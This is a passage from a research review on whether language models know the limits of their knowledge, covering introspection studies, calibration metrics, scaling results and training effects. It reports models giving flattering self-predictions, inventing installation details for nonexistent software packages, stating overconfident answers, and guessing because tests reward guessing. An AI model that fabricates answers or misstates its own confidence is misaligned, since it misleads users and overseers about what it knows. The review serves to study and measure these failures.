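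Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

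Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to respond more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in predicting itself. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would write and then reports the requested property of that answer. This would explain why models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, because a review is too long to work out before writing the first word. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would abandon an answer under pressure. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

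Predicting whether a response will be correct is also harder than predicting its second character because correctness depends on the world as well as on what the model writes. A model could predict perfectly that it will answer "14 June" without detecting that the date is wrong.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also question whether Binder and colleagues' test shows privileged access. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its predictions might fit its own behaviour best even without privileged access. To control for this, Song and colleagues included near-twins, versions of one model trained from different random starting points. They asked 21 open models which sentence in a pair was grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences.

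If a model had privileged access, its answers would match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. But they did not train the models to report on themselves, and their grammar result does not rule out privileged access for factual recall.

Later experiments also disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from access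 to the model's written reasoning, though the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before answering. Song and colleagues' objection about similarity also applies, because the comparison used different families.

The studies that directly test correctness find that a model has little or no advantage over other models in predicting whether its own answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage in models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Masked by Consensus* found a small advantage on factual questions but not in mathematics. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the comparison, the advantage on factual questions that models answered differently was between 0 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the network's layers. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent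 with it coming from the model's attempt to recall the fact. The study measured this advantage with probes rather than from the models' own reports.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models equally well

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied broader claims about behaviour. It tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, running three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user disagreed. The study then compared these rates with predictions from several sources.

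| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
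| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself matched its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general did. They also matched other models' behaviour almost as well, with a correlation of 0.25 compared with 0.27 for its own. When asked about themselves, the models mainly gave more flattering answers, predicting less harmful behaviour and higher test scores than they did for AI agents in general.

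One of the nine sets measured accuracy by academic subject, which is close to asking a model what it knows. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, because the models mostly had low accuracy in the same subjects. A model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with predictions from other models' results, compared with 0.43 for its own predictions. Self-knowledge could therefore add almost nothing to a prediction based on how hard a whole subject is for models in general. A model could still have information about whether it knows individual facts, but these averages would hide it.

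Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train four models to predict their own behaviour, using records of that behaviour. Training on rates across situations improved predictions of those rates, but not predictions based on the exact questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions for single prompts, but not for general tendencies. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Yax and colleagues avoided this problem by having each trained copy predict the accuracy of the unchanged original.

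Blandfort and Pawar's explanation could reconcile their results with those of Binder and colleagues. The second character of a response depends on a single computation, which the model can partly carry out before it answers. The rate at which the model gives way to users across hundreds of conversations isn't contained in any single computation, so the model can only learn it in training, as it would any other fact. Predicting whether the model can recall Ferrisby's birthday is more like predicting the second character, because it concerns only one question. Whether the recalled date is correct is a separate problem.

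### Acting on confidence without stating it

A model might use information about its state without being able to describe it. Ackerman tested this in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* with a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on and raise the team's score.

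Eight of 11 models raised the score on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on factual questions without options. Several models failed because they passed on too many questions or too few, and how often a model passes reflects its caution more than its self-knowledge. Ackerman therefore also measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in an earlier test. By this measure, most models showed some self-knowledge on every set of questions, including the factual ones. The highest correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean that a model passed on exactly the questions it had got wrong.

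Even 0.32 may be too high, because models can use surface cues such as the length of a question. After Ackerman controlled for some of these cues, five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, still showed some ability on all four sets of questions. But Ackerman controlled only for measured cues, so a general sense of difficulty could explain some of the remaining ability.

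In another game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked it to choose again, without showing it that answer. A model that can work out what it said before should avoid repeating it. Several models changed their answers more often when told that the earlier answer was wrong than when told only that it had been lost. But for two of the four models whose probabilities were available, the choices also became more random, which would produce more changes even if the model couldn't work out its earlier answer. These experiments are evidence that models have a limited ability to act on their confidence, but much weaker evidence that they can anticipate their own answers.

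### Can an observer verify a report from text alone?

If a model writes "I'm 90% sure it was 14 June", the user sees only the words. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. Their example is a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded, posed in one possible world where the study exists and another where there is no such researcher.

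If a model's response depends only on the question, it must respond in the same way in a world where the question has an answer and in one where it doesn't. An honest model is defined here as one that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε when an answer exists, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when none does. Being honest in both worlds would require a total probability of at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no model can meet that requirement.

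The algebra is correct, but the assumptions don't fit factual recall well. A model's responses also depend on its parameters, and a world that contains Yamamoto's study would probably produce different training text. The assumption holds only for facts that had no effect on training. The definition of honesty is also too demanding. Ferrisby's birthday exists, so a model that has never learned it and says "I don't know" would count as dishonest. The proof also doesn't depend on the observer seeing only text. Given the same parameters and question, a model would have the same internal probabilities in both worlds, so revealing them would not help.

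Mason and Anand's argument about training is stronger. A supervisor who lacks the resources to check a plausible answer must give it the same reward whether it is true or invented, so rewarding that answer cannot teach the model when to abstain. But the supervisor can check answers to other questions, and the proof does not rule out that what the model learns from those will carry over to the answers the supervisor cannot check. Yax and colleagues found that some of it does, although the tracking of consistency, which misses confident errors, carried over best.

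Mason and Anand argue that adding more judges does not help if each judge sees only what the previous one passes on. That is true of such a chain, but they also assume that no judge can question the model again. An observer who sees only text can still ask the same question several times, and this was enough to show that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing Kalai's birthday.

Their experiments tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions that included invented people, diseases and treaties. The models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in right answers, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. This reversal is not general, since Kumaran found values of 0.51 to 0.77 on questions that had answers. The reversal also counts against the claim that text contains no useful signal. An observer who knew that the scores were reversed could trust the least confident answers most and get an AUROC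 of 0.64 to 0.72, but would first have to check some answers to learn which way to read the scores.

Mason and Anand propose that developers publish the entropy of each token along with the text. In their tests, entropy separated questions with known answers from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. Checking 30% of responses raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2% when they chose the responses by entropy, and to 87.6% when they chose by length. But invented citations had lower entropy than real ones. Entropy is low whenever a model assigns most of the probability to a few tokens, even if the resulting statement is false, so it too can miss confident errors.

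Their argument does hold for a single report about an answer that the user cannot check. "I'm 90% sure" does not show whether the number comes from the model's own state, its record or the general difficulty of the question. A user can still learn how often the model is right when it says 90% by checking its answers to other questions. But Yax and colleagues' results suggest that a model's record on familiar topics may be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones, where it may give a wrong birthday as consistently as a right one.

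## Whether larger models know their limits better

Larger models usually answer more factual questions correctly, partly because they store more facts, as Calderon and colleagues found. The claim that they also know their limits better could mean that their confidence is closer to their accuracy (calibration) or that they are better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones (discrimination). A larger model can store more facts, and even be better calibrated, without being any better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

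### The 2022 evidence

Much of the case that self-knowledge grows with size goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which compared four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a large collection of multiple-choice tasks called BIG-bench, the larger models were better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to the lettered options matched their accuracy more closely. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the tasks, so the improvement may not have come simply from knowing more. Calibration also depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

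Larger models also did better on P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Answers that a model rated above 50% were more accurate than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size, even though larger models' answers were harder to judge. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Without worked examples, though, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated.

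P(IK), a model's estimate of whether it will answer correctly, was less reliable on new kinds of question. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four types of question.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
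| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could still rank arithmetic problems well, but on stories it did only a little better than chance. It also gave nearly all the stories a low P(IK), so its Brier score on them was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Discrimination on new tasks generally improved with size, but even the largest model carried over much less of what it had learned to some tasks than to others.

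Later studies have mostly tested assistants instead of base models, and have often used the confidence the models state in words or numbers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that large models are reasonably well calibrated on average, but that their stated confidence is too high and a poor guide to individual answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) still finds that studies generally link size with better self-monitoring. It notes exceptions among reasoning models, where the smallest model in some families distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones better than the larger models do.

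### Accuracy rising towards a fixed confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 assistant models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer two sets of questions and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 on both sets. Larger models were mostly better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level, while their stated confidence hardly changed.

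The following hypothetical models always state 90% confidence.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easier questions | 40% | 50 points | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Large model, easier questions | 85% | 5 points | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Large model, harder questions | 60% | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The large model looks far better calibrated than the small one on the easier questions. But it has learned nothing about when it is wrong, so its confidence stops matching its accuracy when the questions get harder. A user who sees "90%" cannot tell whether that figure is reliable for the question they asked.

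Shen's results follow this pattern on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on the harder TruthfulQA. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
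| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

The largest Gemma model got 89% of the science questions right, but its confidence was almost useless for identifying the 11% it got wrong. In the Qwen family, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better as model size increased, so a fixed median confidence does not rule out some improvement. In the Llama family, this separation barely changed with size.

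Platt scaling, which corrects overconfidence by fitting a curve to a model's past results, reduced the smallest Gemma model's ECE on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030. Shen proves that a correction of this kind cannot improve discrimination if a higher original confidence always gives a higher corrected confidence, because the answers stay in the same order.

The right correction also varies with the questions. Shen chose confidence cut-offs that kept the error rate on ARC within 20%, then used them on TruthfulQA with five models. All five exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5 14B and 30.6 for Gemma 3 4B. TruthfulQA's questions are misleading as well as difficult, so models might exceed the limit by less on other hard questions.

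Higher accuracy does not always narrow the calibration gap, even on the same questions. In *MIRROR* (2026), accuracy rose with size across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but its measure of the gap stayed flat. Three models are too few to show that size makes no difference.

### Tests with larger models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. The developers do not publish parameter counts, so "larger" here refers to the more expensive product.

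Higher accuracy alone can improve the Brier score, as in the example with confidence fixed at 90%. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) criticises both ECE and the Brier score for mixing how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks that knowledge. A rough way to separate the two is to compare each model's Brier score with that of a forecast that always states the model's average accuracy, a. That forecast scores a(1 − a).

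| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating average accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

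Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but confidence contributes more to Opus's score and accuracy more to Gemini's. The larger Claude and Gemini models still lead the smaller ones, but GPT-5 Nano improves on the constant forecast slightly more than the full GPT-5 does. Nano may have been helped by the scoring rule, which treats unusable answers as guesses at 25% confidence, because it gave no usable answer to 19% of the questions. All the models could also improve their scores by recognising types of question, since calculations were easy for most of them but a question about the colour of a kiosk was not.

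The choice of score can reverse a comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110). ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is a cheaper product, so this comparison does not separate the effect of age from that of size. Each new version of Opus and Sonnet had a better Brier score than the one before.

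In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each estimate, the model gave a range that was meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Depending on the model and its settings, the ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

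This task fixes every model's confidence at 95%, so a model can do better only by making more accurate estimates or giving wider ranges. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value and Haiku's about 91%. Much of Opus's advantage therefore probably comes from better estimates, although it was still badly overconfident.

The two studies differ on whether more reasoning helps. In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, which is close enough to the standard-effort score that the difference could be chance. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened the ranges overall without making them significantly more likely to contain the truth. The questions may explain some of this disagreement, because extra reasoning can catch a mistake in a calculation but cannot supply a health statistic that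 the model lacks.

Size helped less in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions about medical images. The researchers asked each question 20 times and used the agreement between answers as the model's confidence. Moving to the next larger model in the same family improved calibration in eight comparisons and worsened it in seven. These comparisons are not independent, because they came from only five pairs of models, each scored on three groupings of questions.

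From the Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters to the one with 32 billion, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and average confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so both were overconfident by about 30 points. Agreement between answers can rise with size whether or not the answers are right. Errors in reading an image may follow a different pattern from failures to recall a fact, so the study is only indirect evidence about factual knowledge.

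### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis plotted AA-Omniscience results against parameter count for models with public weights. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a higher net score than other models of similar or greater size. Artificial Analysis concludes that size alone does not predict the net score and that other factors, such as training, must matter.

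Among commercial models in the same 2025 test, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort got 39% right with a rate of 81%. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49, because Haiku answered less often. The answers Haiku did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

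Models of similar size and knowledge can differ greatly in caution. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on descriptions of people and things, and both got 38.8% right. Llama gave false descriptions in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that researchers can compare how well models abstain only when the models answer the same share of questions. A model that answers freely might be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Published hallucination rates do not hold the share of questions answered constant. A flat rate across sizes shows that larger models do not reliably decline a larger share of the questions they can't answer, but it does not show whether they could choose better which questions to decline.

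### How the measure changes the result

Studies that use token probabilities often find better discrimination than those that use stated confidence. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the average log probability of each answer's tokens, and the AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.821 to 0.858 in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Shen's AUROC for stated confidence on the science questions stayed between 0.531 and 0.538 for Llama models of the same sizes. Token probabilities may therefore become more informative as models get larger, even when stated confidence does not. The two studies used different questions, which could account for some of the difference.

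Token probabilities do not always improve with size either. In the same study, the AUROC for Qwen3 models rose from 0.755 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.778 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.725 at 8 billion.

Byun and colleagues compared two measures on the same questions. On open questions, agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.764 for InternVL3 8B and 0.643 for Qwen3-VL 8B. Stated confidence reversed the order, with 0.614 for InternVL3 8B and 0.710 for Qwen3-VL 8B. The choice of measure can therefore change which model appears to discriminate better.

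Cacioli measured how much more often models withdrew wrong answers than right ones, and found no consistent trend with size. On the 90 items designed to test self-monitoring, this difference fell with size from 30 to 11 percentage points across three Qwen models, rose from 17 to 28 points across three GPT-5.4 models, and stayed near 17 or 18 points across three Gemma models. The Qwen result is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the largest Qwen model had the biggest difference when averaged over five tasks. That model was also designed for coding, so it differed from the others in more than size. Cacioli ran each item only once.

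Even a real improvement in discrimination can be a by-product of knowing more. Stronger evidence for the right answer makes a model choose it more often and also makes the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) therefore argues that comparisons of discrimination must take accuracy into account.

That adjustment is difficult for open questions. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* used a standard ratio from psychology, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the person performs the task. The ratio requires a choice between two alternatives. On open questions, the method forced the ratio close to 1 whatever the model did, and the revised paper uses another measure. Cacioli had cited the earlier results to support the view that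 more accurate models monitor themselves worse. The correlation between accuracy and monitoring in Cacioli's own data is only 0.16, which does not establish a clear relationship in either direction.

### Impossible requests and unfamiliar names

The effect of size also depends on what the model has to detect. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no one could properly fulfil. Some were mathematically impossible or self-contradictory. Others referred to a plausible but nonexistent software package or feature. The table gives the share of requests for which models wrote code with no real basis.

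| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent names | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A model can learn a general rule, such as the impossibility of compressing every file, and apply it to a new request. It cannot use such a rule to determine that a package called "dotenv-vault-lite" does not exist. It would have to detect that it has no record of the name, much as it would with Maud Ferrisby's birthday. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study with 671 billion parameters, invented details for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. It supplied installation commands and settings for "dotenv-vault-lite", and 16 of the 17 models answered the same request as if the package existed.

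The groups differ in age as well as size. The models with up to 7 billion parameters date from 2023 and 2024, and those with 80 billion or more from 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within a family give mixed results. Across all the requests, the rate fell from 69% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version, but it was 46% for both the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model did better on theoretical impossibilities by only 4 percentage points, or about five requests, and the smaller one did better on nonexistent names by 1 point.

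The clearest exception on nonexistent names was MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, which invented details in 31% of those cases. But it also reached its output limit without answering on 28 of 361 requests, including eight that it could have fulfilled. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit eightfold for those 28 requests, it still failed to answer five.

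## How training shapes what models admit

Two models of similar size and knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B did. Training probably explains much of that difference. Pretraining tends to produce probabilities that match how often a model is right, but it doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know". Post-training can teach this, but it often makes the probabilities less accurate.

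### Why predicting text produces calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimises −log p(x), which grows quickly when a model gives a low probability to the text that actually appears. Suppose a model gives its preferred next word a probability of 80% in a group of similar sentences, but the word is right in only 60% of them. Treating all other words as one alternative, the average loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.78.

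At 60%, the loss would be 0.67, the lowest possible unless the model learns to tell the sentences apart. Training therefore lowers a probability of 80% towards 60% and would raise one of 40%.

Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They take all the responses whose probability under the model is above a chosen threshold, and define δ as the difference between the model's total probability for these responses and their share of the training text. If δ is not zero, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above or below 1, then rescaling all the model's probabilities to sum to 1, would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because δ is measured at only one threshold.

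A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being Maud Ferrisby's birthday, its probabilities are correct given no information. But the software then picks one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Writers of training text seldom say "I don't know." An obituary usually gives a birthday or leaves it out, and rarely says that the writer doesn't know it. A model that matches its training text will say "I don't know" about as often as the writers did, and that rate is largely unrelated to how often the model itself lacks the fact.

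### From recognising false answers to producing them

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' argument links writing an answer to a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. In this task, half the examples are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can do the task if researchers count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid answers, then

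error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ.

A calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false ones. For example, a model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 rejects every date, including the true one, because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364. It is wrong on all the valid examples, which make up half the test. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

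Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has no way of knowing. In this method, the share of examples seen exactly once in training estimates the chance that the next example will be new. The share of birthdays seen only once therefore estimates the share of birthday questions that never appeared in training, and so sets a lower bound on errors.

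The full result allows for chance. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a billion examples and a 20% share, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the minimum is 18.9% before subtracting δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts about 90 percentage points, so the formula sets no useful limit.

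The newer proof covers questions and the option of saying "I don't know", both of which an earlier proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* left out. The newer proof applies only to calibrated models, so it does not support the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining much more often than its training text does, which would make δ large and leave the model uncalibrated. Post-training could teach a model to do this.

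### Why most tests reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to teach abstention because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated fair that contains fabrications.

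Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, it scores 0.3 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then scores

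p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

on average by answering, which is above zero only when p is above t.

| Threshold | Points deducted for a wrong answer | Average score from answering at 30% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.13 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

The paper gives the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its formula gives 3. Stating the threshold in the question lets a single model do well at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

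Some tests, including AA-Omniscience, already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the main tests still need to change, because a few such tests have little influence while most of the prominent ones reward guessing. They add that even when models can search for answers, the same grading rewards a guess if the search fails.

The argument about tests has less support than the mathematical argument about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show how tests assign points, but report no experiment in which different grading changed a model's behaviour. Santosh Vempala, a member of the team, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk.

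A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if a model is generally more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions but equally confident in every answer. If the penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, the model scores best by declining every question, which removes its right answers along with its errors.

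### How post-training affects calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right, before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the base model was "highly calibrated", but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. However, post-training greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

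*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six open models. It tested each assistant with both plain text and the chat format that marks who is speaking. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, calculated from the probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Base model | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat format |
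|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised expected calibration error by 0.13 on average, and the chat format raised it by another 0.03. Accuracy rose in all six models, so calibration worsened because confidence rose more than accuracy did.

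The base models' good calibration did not extend to the confidence they stated in writing. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them for their confidence as a percentage, their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.17 and 0.52. The assistants in chat format did worse, at 0.41 to 0.71.

Earlier research offers two explanations for the effect of post-training. The models that score answers during training may give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. Training on human preferences may also concentrate probability on one preferred answer at the expense of other plausible ones. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods and found that calibration was worst with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced the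 error.

Rewarding bad behaviour does not always measurably affect calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training that rewarded Qwen3-8B for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Despite the paper's title, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance. The training was short, so a longer run might have had a larger effect.

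### More confidence in its "own" answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They presented the same answer either as the assistant's reply or as something the user supplied with the question, then asked how likely the answer was to be right.

On average, models were more confident in the assistant's answer than in the user's, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". If models simply deferred to users, the difference would go the other way. The researchers call this ownership bias. The difference ranged from 1.5 to 46 points across individual models, and was 8 to 22 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

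The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's reply in turn, so the models hadn't chosen these answers, and three out of four were wrong. Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the assistant's, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. The bias therefore does not depend on the model having worked out the answer. Some of it may come from the wording, because at least one version of the test asked about "your answer" in the first case and "the answer" in the second.

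This suggests a simple remedy, which is to put the model's answer in a user message and ask about it there. On MMLU, this reduced expected calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. When the researchers asked the same questions without answer options, the reduction was 0.06 to 0.18. The bias was similar for right and wrong answers, so removing it mainly lowers confidence and may not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

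### Learning certainty from a teacher that has the answer

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, another possible source of overconfidence. In the versions they tested, a model attempts a question as the "student". The same model then acts as the "teacher", with extra information such as the right answer or feedback from a checking program. The teacher computes a probability for each token in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

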